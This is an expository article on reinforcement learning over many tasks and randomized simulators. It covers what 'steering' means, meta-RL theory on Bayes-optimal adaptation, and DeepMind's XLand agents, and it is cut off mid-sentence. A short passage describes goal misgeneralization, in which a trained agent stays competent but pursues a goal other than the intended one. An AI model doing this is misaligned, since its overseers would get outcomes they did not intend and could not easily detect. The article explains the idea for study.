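# Generally Capable Agents from Many-Task Reinforcement Learning and Randomized Simulation

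## Reinforcement learning on many tasks, and what steering means

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act by trial and error, with a numerical score as feedback. The best-known programs trained this way each mastered a single game. Some researchers have instead trained programs on very large collections of varied tasks, or in simulators whose physics changes from one run to the next, and have rewarded them mainly for results. The AI company DeepMind did this with its XLand agents, which play games in computer-generated 3D worlds, and OpenAI did it with a robot hand that learned in simulation. Both systems experimented, adapted and worked around obstacles in conditions they had not met in training. Their behaviour bears on whether rewarding results tends to produce systems that reliably bring results about and, if so, what this reveals about how those systems work.

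### The learning loop

An *agent* is a program that acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, and uses it to update an internal state that serves as its memory. A rule called the *policy* turns that state into an *action*, and the environment then produces the next observation. Some steps also bring a *reward*, a number the designers define to reflect what they want. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

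An *episode* is one continuous run over which the agent keeps its memory. It contains one or more attempts at a task, called *trials*. Some tasks end naturally. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls. Other tasks, such as traffic control, have no natural end.

Agents usually learn to maximize a discounted total of reward, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward at one end. With γ at 0, only the step that enters the rewarded square has any value. With γ at 1, an agent in the middle has no reason to prefer either direction, because it can always reach the reward eventually. With γ at 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value, even though no path was specified.

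An agent often sees only part of its situation, which is called *partial observation*. For example, a player with a first-person view cannot see behind a wall. The policy must then use past observations as well as the current one, either by taking in the last few together or by using a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. Murphy notes that the first method misses anything that happened long before.

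### From one game to a distribution of tasks

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go after starting with only the basic rules. But as DeepMind noted in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), it had to train from scratch on each game. Variety within a single game does not remove this limit. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the technical paper on XLand, observe that game-playing agents often cope with new maps and opponents because the aim of the game stays the same, but can fail catastrophically when the aim changes.

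The alternative is to train on a *task distribution*: a set of tasks together with the probability of drawing each one. In the simplest version, training looks for the policy with the highest average value over the distribution,

J(π) = E[ V(π, x) ], with task x drawn at random,

where π is the policy and V(π, x) is the discounted reward it can expect on task x. The average changes what pays. A habit that wins one task and loses a thousand others raises the score of an agent that trains on that one task, and lowers the score of an agent that trains on all of them.

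Such a distribution needs more tasks than people could write by hand. *Procedural generation* uses an algorithm to make the worlds or tasks instead. In XLand, the generator lays out terrain from prepared tiles, scatters coloured objects over it and gives each player a goal built from simple relations such as "near" or "holding". The controls and physics are the same in every task.

*Domain randomization* is another way to widen the distribution. Designers vary the simulator's physics and appearance during training, for instance friction, weight or lighting, so that the policy will also work on a real robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy that depends on one precise value of friction will fail when the true value differs. A policy trained to work across a wide range of values may handle the real world as one more variation.

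### Rewarding results and rewarding progress

*Outcome reward* arrives only when a stated result holds, and its designers say nothing about how to reach that result. XLand's reward is a clear case. At each time step a player receives 1 if its goal is satisfied in the current state of the world, and 0 otherwise. Over a game of 900 steps, about two minutes of play, Stooke and colleagues define the value of a policy on a task as

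V(π, x) = E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀ ],

where each r is 0 or 1. This is the expected number of steps for which the goal holds, with early steps counting for more. A player with the goal "be near the purple cube" earns the same whether it walked there, climbed there or started there. The design follows an old maxim of the field, which Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, put as a rule that a goal should specify "what we want to achieve, not how".

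The drawback is that outcome reward can be sparse. If almost every state gives no reward, an untrained agent may never reach one that does, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers often respond with *shaped reward*, which also rewards intermediate progress or a preferred way of acting. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

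Designers can prevent some of this by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The footballer then gets a bonus for approaching the ball but loses it by stepping away, so circling the ball gains nothing. Over a whole run the bonuses cancel in pairs and leave a constant that does not depend on the agent's choices, so the best policy is the same as it was without them. Ordinary shaping terms do not guarantee this.

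Another way to deal with sparse reward is to change the tasks instead of the reward. DeepMind used an *automatic curriculum*, which keeps choosing tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the agent, so that even a beginner sometimes succeeds. Whether designers change the reward or the tasks affects how to interpret the results. If they reward a robot for moving its fingers in a certain way, they have partly specified the finger movements themselves, whereas a reward based only on an object's final position leaves those movements unspecified.

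### Steering

*Steering* here means reliably bringing about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner workings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare steering systems to engines in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all are engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. The supplement's example of a steering system is the chess program Stockfish, which checkmates its human opponent whatever the opponent tries.

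Steering is a matter of degree. *The Road to Wanting*, a companion piece by Yudkowsky and Soares, begins with a rock, which rolls downhill but stops in the first ravine that catches it. A thermostat can hold a house between 70°F and 74°F through a fair range of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater without end because it can't detect that heating isn't changing the reading. An animal that drops a failing method and tries another can bring about its outcome in still more situations.

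Describing goals from the outside is much older than these examples. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with showing that a system can be goal-directed simply by sensing the gap between its current state and a target and acting to close it. Daniel Dennett gave the approach its best-known form, the *intentional stance*. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. In a 1988 summary of his book, Dennett counted anything that this method predicts well as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, applies the method to a plant. One can predict how its leaves will turn by supposing that it aims for the most light and believes that facing the source is the way to get it.

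Steering is a narrower idea than Dennett's, because a good prediction is not enough and the outcome must also persist when circumstances change. Both ideas differ from a third that is common in writing on AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some objective. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which people optimized to keep water in the bottle, but which is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm.

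### How rewarding outcomes could select for steering

A thermostat steers because an engineer chose its parts for that purpose. *Selected steering* is steering that arose because training rewarded the outcome, without designers specifying the behaviour. The argument for expecting it has two parts.

An outcome reward depends on the state of the world, not on how the network chose its actions. Two policies that produce the same results therefore earn the same reward, even if one computes a plan and the other applies many small habits. Other features of training, such as the network's design or how easily learning finds each solution, may favour one of them.

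The second concerns variety. Stooke and colleagues describe a player whose only goal is to be near a purple sphere. If the sphere starts beside it, the player can stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search, and perhaps remember which paths it has tried. If the sphere is rolling away, the player has to intercept it or stop it with a gadget that freezes objects for five seconds. The designers don't reward these actions themselves. But over a distribution that contains all these worlds, any fixed routine fails in most of them, so the policies that score well are those that end up near the sphere by whatever means each world allows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that, in evolution, animals that could pursue food or shelter past a wider range of obstacles left more offspring. They also compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned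 the street map. Both can drive the practised route, but only the driver with the map can plan a route between two new points.

The argument is weaker if the training routes are few, or so numerous that they cover everything the driver will ever face, because memorized turns may then be enough. The amount of steering that training selects for should therefore depend on how wide the task distribution is and how easily a network can store habits.

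Selection also doesn't determine which goal an agent ends up pursuing. According to *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, training an agent on an outcome can make it robustly pursue something that only correlated with that outcome during training. Its example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who like good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. The corresponding failure in machine learning is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its reward was meant to teach.

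### Four tests

The definition of steering suggests four tests for any trained agent, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

One test of steering is whether the agent still succeeds when the experimenter changes the layout, the positions of objects or the initial state of the robot. Success is weak evidence of steering unless other behaviour would have failed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze that contains a black hole in place of cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it runs, so the outcome is the same whether it wanders at random or pursues the hole. A good experiment therefore reports what a random or untrained agent achieves on the same tasks.

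*Does it recover from obstacles?* The experimenter interferes after the agent has started. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that this happened forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and pulled the cricket straight in. Because the colonies differed, one striking trial is not enough to judge a whole type of system. Like the second wasp, a trained agent can change its method if its memory lets it improve during use while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this *test-time adaptation*.

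*Does it follow a change of goal?* In XLand the goal is part of each observation, so an experimenter can replace it and see whether the agent uses its skills to pursue the new one. Unlike the other tests, failing this one does not rule out steering. Stockfish does not respond to an instruction to lose, but it still steers. An agent that continues towards the old goal may be steering very well, in which case the test shows which outcome it steers towards.

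To test whether an agent copes with conditions absent from training, experimenters reserve some tasks for testing only. Success on such a *held-out task* at the first attempt, without further training, is *zero-shot generalization*. Some held-out tasks are fresh draws from the generator used in training, while others are games or physical disturbances that the generator would hardly ever produce. Success on fresh draws is close to what training already rewarded, so results on the more distant tasks are more informative.

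Similar criteria appear in work on newer systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, includes resilience and adaptation among the components of goal-directed behaviour. It also describes FIT-Eval, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose. The grades range from purely reactive behaviour, through keeping a goal despite distractors, to persistent policies that generalize across contexts.

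An agent that fails a test may be pursuing a different outcome, or it may lack the skill to reach the intended one. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to separate these explanations by first measuring the agent's abilities in controlled settings, then comparing its behaviour on the full task with the best that an agent of those abilities could do.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its run fits all three descriptions. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection limits what the four tests can show but does not make them meaningless. Once an experimenter has named an outcome and a range of conditions, they can measure how often the agent brings that outcome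 about. More than one description may still fit the results, and the best way to narrow the choice is to build situations in which the descriptions predict different actions, for example by moving the cheese and leaving other food in its place.

### What it does, why it does it, and what goes on inside

The tests measure what an agent does, but researchers cannot tell from success rates alone what caused the behaviour. To show that outcome reward selected it, they would have to change the reward or the task distribution, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the behaviour changed. These systems seldom allow such a clean comparison. For example, DeepMind's XLand agents use a network with an attention mechanism that focuses on estimates of the current game's subgoals, so some of their responsiveness to goals may come from that design.

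Researchers study what happens inside a network by *probing*, which means training a small classifier to read information from the network's internal activity. In one study that Rajcic and Søgaard examine, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell apart networks that had learned from sparse and from dense training signals, and treated sparse training as the mark of goal-directedness. Such a probe depends on the assumptions its makers used to label the examples. Inner workings still matter, because similar behaviour can come from different objectives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of the right objective as systems grow more capable, since a system with another objective may find good behaviour useful.

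DeepMind's researchers also found it hard to pinpoint intention when they watched their agents build ramps and move objects until a goal was satisfied. The behaviours "often appear to be accidental", they wrote, but occurred consistently.

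## Theory: why varied tasks reward experimentation and adaptation

Fixed routines fail across a wide range of tasks, but that alone does not explain why a policy would experiment. A small example shows when experimenting is worth the time it takes.

### Three boxes

A prize sits in one of three closed boxes. In each trial the agent opens one box and earns 1 if the prize is inside and 0 otherwise. The box then closes. The prize stays in the same box for all six trials of an episode and moves to a random box at the start of the next episode.

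A policy without memory that opens boxes at random finds the prize in a third of its trials, so it averages 6 × 1/3 = 2 prizes per episode. Always opening the first box gives the same average, because it earns 6 prizes in a third of episodes and none in the others. A policy with memory can try a new box each time until it finds the prize, then return to that box for the rest of the episode. It is equally likely to find the prize on the first, second or third trial, which earns it 6, 5 or 4 prizes, so it averages 5.

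The reward counts only prizes, but a policy can't average 5 without searching and remembering. These skills help only if each episode has several trials and the prize's box varies between episodes. If an episode has one trial, both policies have an expected reward of 1/3, because there is no later trial in which to use what the agent learned. If the prize is in the same box in every episode, a policy can store the answer in its weights and earn 6. Training then favours memorizing the answer, and the agent doesn't learn to explore.

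Searching takes no extra trials here, because an untried box is also the best choice for winning the next prize. Suppose instead that there are ten boxes and the agent can use one trial to read a sign that shows where the prize is. Searching box by box now yields 2.1 prizes on average, while reading the sign first guarantees 5. Reading the sign helps only because the agent doesn't know which box holds the prize. Outcome reward can therefore select for an action that never produces the outcome directly.

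### Acting on updated beliefs

The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. An agent that doesn't know which task it faces can hold a probability for each possibility. Researchers call these probabilities its *belief*. It revises them after each observation with Bayes' rule:

new P(θ) ∝ old P(θ) × P(observation | θ),

where θ stands for a possible task. With three boxes, the belief starts at 1/3 for each. One empty box changes it to 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and a second empty box leaves only one possibility.

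A *Bayes-optimal* agent, whose behaviour researchers also call *Bayes-adaptive*, always takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward under its current belief. The value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[ r + max Q(h′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history after the agent has seen the result, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Because h′ includes the new information, the formula gives an action credit for what it reveals. Reading the sign has an immediate reward of 0 but leads to a history worth 5.

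*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from Thompson sampling, which draws one possible task at random from the current belief and acts as if it were the true one. With ten boxes, Thompson sampling would never read the sign, because reading it is never the best action for an agent that assumes it knows where the prize is.

Exact Bayes-optimal behaviour usually takes too much computation to find, since the number of histories an agent may have to distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. One exception is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. For some bandits, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score calculated for each arm. Researchers can therefore compare a network trained on bandits with a known optimum or a close approximation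 to it.

### Training a network to learn

Two papers from 2016 introduced the method that most later work follows. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) built on earlier work by Hochreiter and colleagues, who had trained recurrent networks on series of related prediction tasks. At each step, the network also received the correct answer from the previous step. After training, it could improve on a new task even with its weights fixed, because it learned by updating its memory.

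Wang and colleagues carried this over to reinforcement learning by feeding the network its last action and the reward that followed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same design. Training draws a task, clears the network's memory and lets the network act on that task for a whole episode. A standard algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. In RL² the memory persists through several attempts at the same task, so gathering information in early attempts can increase the reward in later ones. The paper calls each attempt an episode and the whole series a trial, the reverse of the terms used here. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the development from this method to the Adaptive Agent, a later DeepMind system trained in XLand.

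Wang and colleagues first used bandits with two arms, each giving a reward with a randomly chosen probability. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls, the network played new bandits with frozen weights. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods, but more than the Gittins index. The published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may do worse. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

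A learned procedure can also exploit regularities in its tasks. In another experiment, the two arms' reward probabilities always summed to 1, so every pull gave information about both arms. Standard bandit algorithms ignore this link unless modified to use it.

Duan and colleagues tested larger bandits. For 50 arms, the average total reward over 1,000 problems was as follows.

| Pulls per problem | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² network |
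|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network slightly outscored the researchers' approximation to the Gittins index on the shortest problems and fell behind it on the longest. To find the cause, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better policy that reinforcement learning had failed to find. The pattern was the same on random problems with ten states and five actions, where RL² led its best competitor by 156.2 to 150.2 with 10 attempts per problem and trailed by 1913.7 to 1973.9 with 100.

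### Why memory comes to track beliefs

Ortega and colleagues explain how training can lead a network to act on Bayesian beliefs without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn task, without identifying it to the network. Among episodes that begin with the same history, tasks that are more likely to produce that history appear more often, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The network receives the same inputs in all these episodes and cannot tell them apart, so the policy that scores best on average is the best policy for the Bayesian belief about which task it faces.

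The network's memory doesn't have to store whole histories to do this. To predict tosses of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, it needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The best forecast for heads is

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. They plotted its memory states and found a grid much like the one these two counts would produce. They call the premise that training finds the best solution "a very strong assumption".

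Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested that premise on 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the optimal behavior. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, and every episode lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

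The researchers also compared the two systems' internal workings. They trained a second network to translate the trained network's memory states into states of the optimal agent. From the translated states, the optimal agent largely produced the same outputs as the trained network. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks kept distinctions that the task doesn't need. For example, a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both amount to two heads and one tail.

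On the bandits, the memory states of untrained networks also translated well, perhaps because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The match in outputs is therefore better evidence that training produced something like a belief. Several small experiments in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) also support interpreting the memory as a belief about the task.

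These results cover tasks simple enough that the optimum can be computed. Training reached it with two arms and 20 steps. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, the networks of Duan and colleagues improved on random choice by only about 88% as much as the Gittins method did.

### Randomized physics as a hidden task

A robot's simulator can pose the same kind of problem as the boxes. If friction changes between episodes and the robot cannot observe it directly, the robot does best by working out the friction from how objects move. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a mathematical account of domain randomization. They model the simulator as a set of possible worlds with different physics, and each episode takes place in a randomly chosen one. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average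 value over the set, and that the set includes the real world.

They measure the cost of moving from simulation to reality as

Gap(π) = V\*(real) − V^π(real),

the difference between the value of the best policy for the real world and the value of the trained policy π in it. To bound this gap, they imagine a policy that first tests its surroundings and rules out worlds that don't fit, then does what is best in the remaining one. Suppose this explorer loses at most C in each of M worlds. The policy with the best average can't have an average loss above C, so its losses over all the worlds add up to at most MC. No loss is negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most MC.

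When some action distinguishes each pair of worlds clearly enough, the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in an episode. When worlds may be hard to tell apart, the gap grows at most roughly with √H. At that rate, an episode a hundred times longer has about ten times the total gap but a tenth of the gap per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can improve on √H in the worst case.

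These bounds require that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. If a mistake can trap it permanently, the gap may grow in proportion to H, and the trained policy may be useless. Memory is also essential, because without it a policy can't use earlier observations to identify its world. For example, if a cart's motor may be wired forwards or backwards, no fixed rule for pushing against its drift works for both, but a controller that remembers what its last push did can correct itself. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize, but that a controller using past observations can.

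Real simulators vary many quantities over continuous ranges, so training almost never draws the exact physics of the real world. The bound of Chen and colleagues then depends on the chance of drawing a world close to the real one. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that with uniform random sampling, this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of varied quantities. If ten quantities each had to fall within the right tenth of their range, one draw in ten billion would qualify. The theory then gives almost no guarantee, and designers need good prior knowledge of the real system to choose their ranges.

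Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the optimal policy does. They prove that it scores nearly as well as a policy that identifies its world and then acts, but not that it works the same way.

### Unseen levels as hidden information

An agent can face hidden information even when it observes the full state of its environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. With a limited number of training zoos, it can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map because it has seen too few maps to interpret a new one reliably, so looking through the windows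 may be the better strategy.

The researchers reproduced the problem with a game in which an agent guesses the type of clothing in a picture until it is correct, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, learned to give the same label at every step, so when it was wrong about a new picture it stayed wrong. A variant that eliminated labels one by one performed equally well in training and better on new pictures. Elimination is also the strategy in the three-box search, but here the agent had no reason to learn it in training because it already knew the label of every training picture.

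Ghosh and colleagues treat whatever the training levels do not determine as a hidden task. Performance on new levels equals average performance over the worlds that remain possible, if the assumed probabilities of those worlds are right. The best policy for new levels therefore generally needs memory. It may also take actions that are not optimal in any one of those worlds, such as reading the sign when there are ten boxes. A policy that is optimal in one possible world, or even in most of them, can do very badly on new levels.

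They tested a method based on this account, LEEP, on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels and penalizes each policy for disagreeing with the combination of all four. On new levels, it did better than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and about as well in a fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from. LEEP's mathematics concerns policies without memory, so these gains are better evidence for this account of the problem than for memory as the solution.

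As with the driver who memorizes turns, the pressure to explore therefore weakens when a network can memorize its training levels.

### What a capable agent must encode

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a *causal model* of that environment. A causal model is a map of which things influence which, together with the probabilities involved.

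The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit. An experimenter turns on the lamp's switch with probability q and otherwise forces the lamp off. If the switch lights the lamp with probability a, the lamp is lit with probability q × a, and the agent should bet on "lit" when this exceeds 1/2. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, a must be 0.8. By trying enough combinations of changes and noting where the best decision switches, Richens and Everitt reconstruct the whole model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

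The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of a large class of changes to the environment, and its policy for each one must be available to the experimenter.
- The environment must affect which decision is best.
- The agent's decision must not change the environment that determines its reward. A bet on a lamp meets this condition, but moving an object does not.

The last condition excludes nearly every agent that acts in a game or controls a robot, so the theorem does not apply directly to XLand or robot hands. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and others, 2025) addresses agents that act over many steps and receive goals in a formal language, which can specify events in order, such as reaching one place and then another. The paper argues that a sufficiently general agent of this kind must have learned the probabilities with which its actions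 change the state of the world, and gives an algorithm for recovering those probabilities from its behaviour. An optimal agent that looks only at immediate results need not have learned them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the conclusion to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar results for robust decisions under uncertainty.

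These proofs show that information about the world can be recovered from a capable agent's choices, which is a weaker claim than the word "contain" suggests. A printed table of the best bet for every value of q would give the same 0.8 as the betting agent, although nothing in the table simulates a lamp. Determining whether a network holds that information in a separate part, or consults it before acting, requires experiments on its internal activity. The term "world model" adds to the confusion because, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among others.

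Savage proved earlier that agents who satisfy certain axioms of rationality act as if they maximized expected utility under some model of the world. This model describes the agent's choices and may be wrong about the world. The newer theorems assume that the agent succeeds in the actual environment, so the model they recover matches it. Because of this assumption, they don't apply to agents that succeed on only some of the tasks.

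### From ideal policies to trained networks

Most of these results concern policies that are optimal or close to it. They don't establish that training by *gradient descent*, the repeated small adjustment of weights, will find such policies. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the network must be expressive enough and training must find the best solution overall to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues note that one or both of these conditions may fail on complex tasks, and that little is known about the imperfect solutions training then produces.

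Designers also lack a theory for choosing the tasks. Ortega and colleagues knew of no adequate formal language for determining what property a set of tasks needs to teach a given ability. They also point out that training for the highest average result ignores how widely results vary. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator should explore the real world cautiously, but this training penalizes a rare disaster only by its effect on the average. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) shows that changes to the training procedure can make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge, at least on basic decision problems.

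Finally, a Bayes-optimal agent is optimal for the task distribution it trained on. In the three-box example, the prize stayed in the same box throughout each training episode. If the prize instead moved to the next box after each success, the trained agent might keep opening the box where it last found the prize, or it might start searching again. Both responses are compatible with a perfect training score, so the theory can't predict which one a particular network will give.

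## DeepMind's XLand agents: training and scores

DeepMind built XLand, a collection of 3D games, for its 2021 experiment. Researchers can calculate the best policy for a pair of slot machines and compare a trained network with it, but nobody can do this for XLand. DeepMind's researchers therefore needed a way to find useful training tasks and a way to score agents without knowing the best possible score. Both solutions affect what the results show about selected steering.

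### Worlds, games and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world sets the terrain, the starting positions of objects and players, and the gadget each player carries. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are other agents, and depending on their goals they may help the agent, ignore it or get in its way.

After placing each tile of terrain, the generator rules out neighbours that would not connect. Many random layouts are easy to cross, so the researchers also evolved harder ones. Starting with an open room, they trained an agent whose goal was always to be near a yellow cube. They then altered the room slightly and let the agent play the new version 100 times. If it succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of its attempts, they kept that version and altered it again. As the agent improved, the worlds they kept developed long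 routes, forks and narrow paths that were easy to fall off. Training and test worlds both came largely from this process.

Goals use four relations: *near*, *on*, *seeing* and *holding*. Applied to nine objects, two kinds of player and five floor colours, they give 212 conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". Each condition is either true or false at a given moment, and a goal may also require one to be false. A goal lists one or more *options*, and each option lists conditions that must hold together. For example, a player's goal might be

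(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent AND be near the yellow sphere).

If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each step is

r = max over options [ min over the conditions in that option ].

A player that is near the yellow sphere with empty hands gets 0 from the first option. If the opponent is in view, the player gets 1 from the second option, so its reward for that step is 1.

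The same notation can express hide and seek, where the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is not to be seen. One of them is always winning, so the game is fully competitive. If both players have to bring the same pyramid to the same sphere, the game is fully cooperative. Random combinations of conditions almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the generator edits goals repeatedly until a game approaches a level of competitiveness chosen by the designers.

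Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts, counting only those whose ramps connect and in which a player can move freely around at least half of the world. For two players whose goals have three options of three conditions each, they estimate more than 10³⁷ different games.

Agents trained on only a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 different games with 4,000 worlds. That averages about 65 plays per task and more than 50,000 per world. An agent could have memorized individual worlds, so only tests in new worlds could show whether it had learned to navigate in general.

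The network's size limits how much it could have memorized. In an online discussion of DeepMind's announcement, a reader cited an estimate by Marius Hobbhahn that the network has about 3.5 million weights. If that is right, it has roughly one weight per training task, far too few to store a separate routine for each.

### What the agent receives

At every step the agent receives a colour image 96 pixels wide and 72 high, its own last action, its goal, and readings that show whether it is holding an object and how far away that object is. The network receives the goal as a grid of numbers that encodes the goal's options and conditions, although DeepMind's announcement describes it as text. The agent does not see the other players' goals.

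The agent's policy also never receives the reward as an input, although a part of the network that estimates future reward receives the last reward during training. This is a major difference from the slot-machine networks of Wang and colleagues, which relied on receiving every reward as an input. An XLand agent has to judge from its observations whether its goal is currently met.

An XLand episode is a single trial. Unlike a single trial with the three boxes, it gives the agent a reason to search, because finding a hidden sphere early lets the agent earn reward for the rest of the trial. Training still favours speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 13 seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 30 seconds away for about 10%.

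### The goal-attention module

The designers built the structure of XLand's goals into the network. A recurrent network first turns the stream of images into a memory state, without access to the goal. A small classifier then estimates which of the goal's conditions hold. During training, the simulator supplies the correct labels, so the agent learns to recognize "near" and "holding" from direct supervision as well as from reward.

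The *goal-attention module*, which DeepMind calls GOAT, combines the memory, these estimates and the goal. It does this once for the whole goal and once more for each option. Each pass picks out the relevant part of the memory and predicts how much reward the agent would collect if it pursued only that option until the end of the episode. The module then blends the results, giving pass *i* the weight

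αᵢ = exp(vᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / 0.1),

where vᵢ is the predicted value from that pass.

For example, a player's goal might be to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. The module's predictions, on its own internal scale, are 0.5 for the whole goal, 0.8 for the purple sphere and 0.2 for the yellow one. The purple sphere then gets 95% of the weight, and the agent acts almost as if holding it were the only goal. If a co-player takes the purple sphere and the two spheres' predictions swap, the yellow sphere gets 95% instead.

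The module is based on the idea that a goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option, because a player can pursue that option and ignore the others. Stooke and colleagues proved this for optimal policies and added training penalties that push the network's predictions for the whole goal towards the same pattern.

The network therefore predicts and compares the results of pursuing different options. The designers specified the comparison, and training only had to make the predictions accurate, so the comparison is not evidence that training produced an internal chooser. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that readers could easily overestimate how far the agent had learned to understand instructions, because the module runs a separate copy of itself for each option and the meaning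 of "or" is thus built into the network.

Because the module comes after the memory, the network can estimate the value of a different goal without replaying its past observations. Stooke and colleagues suggest this may be why the agent copes when an experimenter changes its goal partway through an episode, although its goal never changed mid-episode in training.

### Choosing the training tasks

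The reinforcement learning algorithm, called V-MPO, trains each agent on tasks that the automatic curriculum picks for it. To decide whether a candidate task is worth using, the training system plays it ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. The task has to pass three checks:

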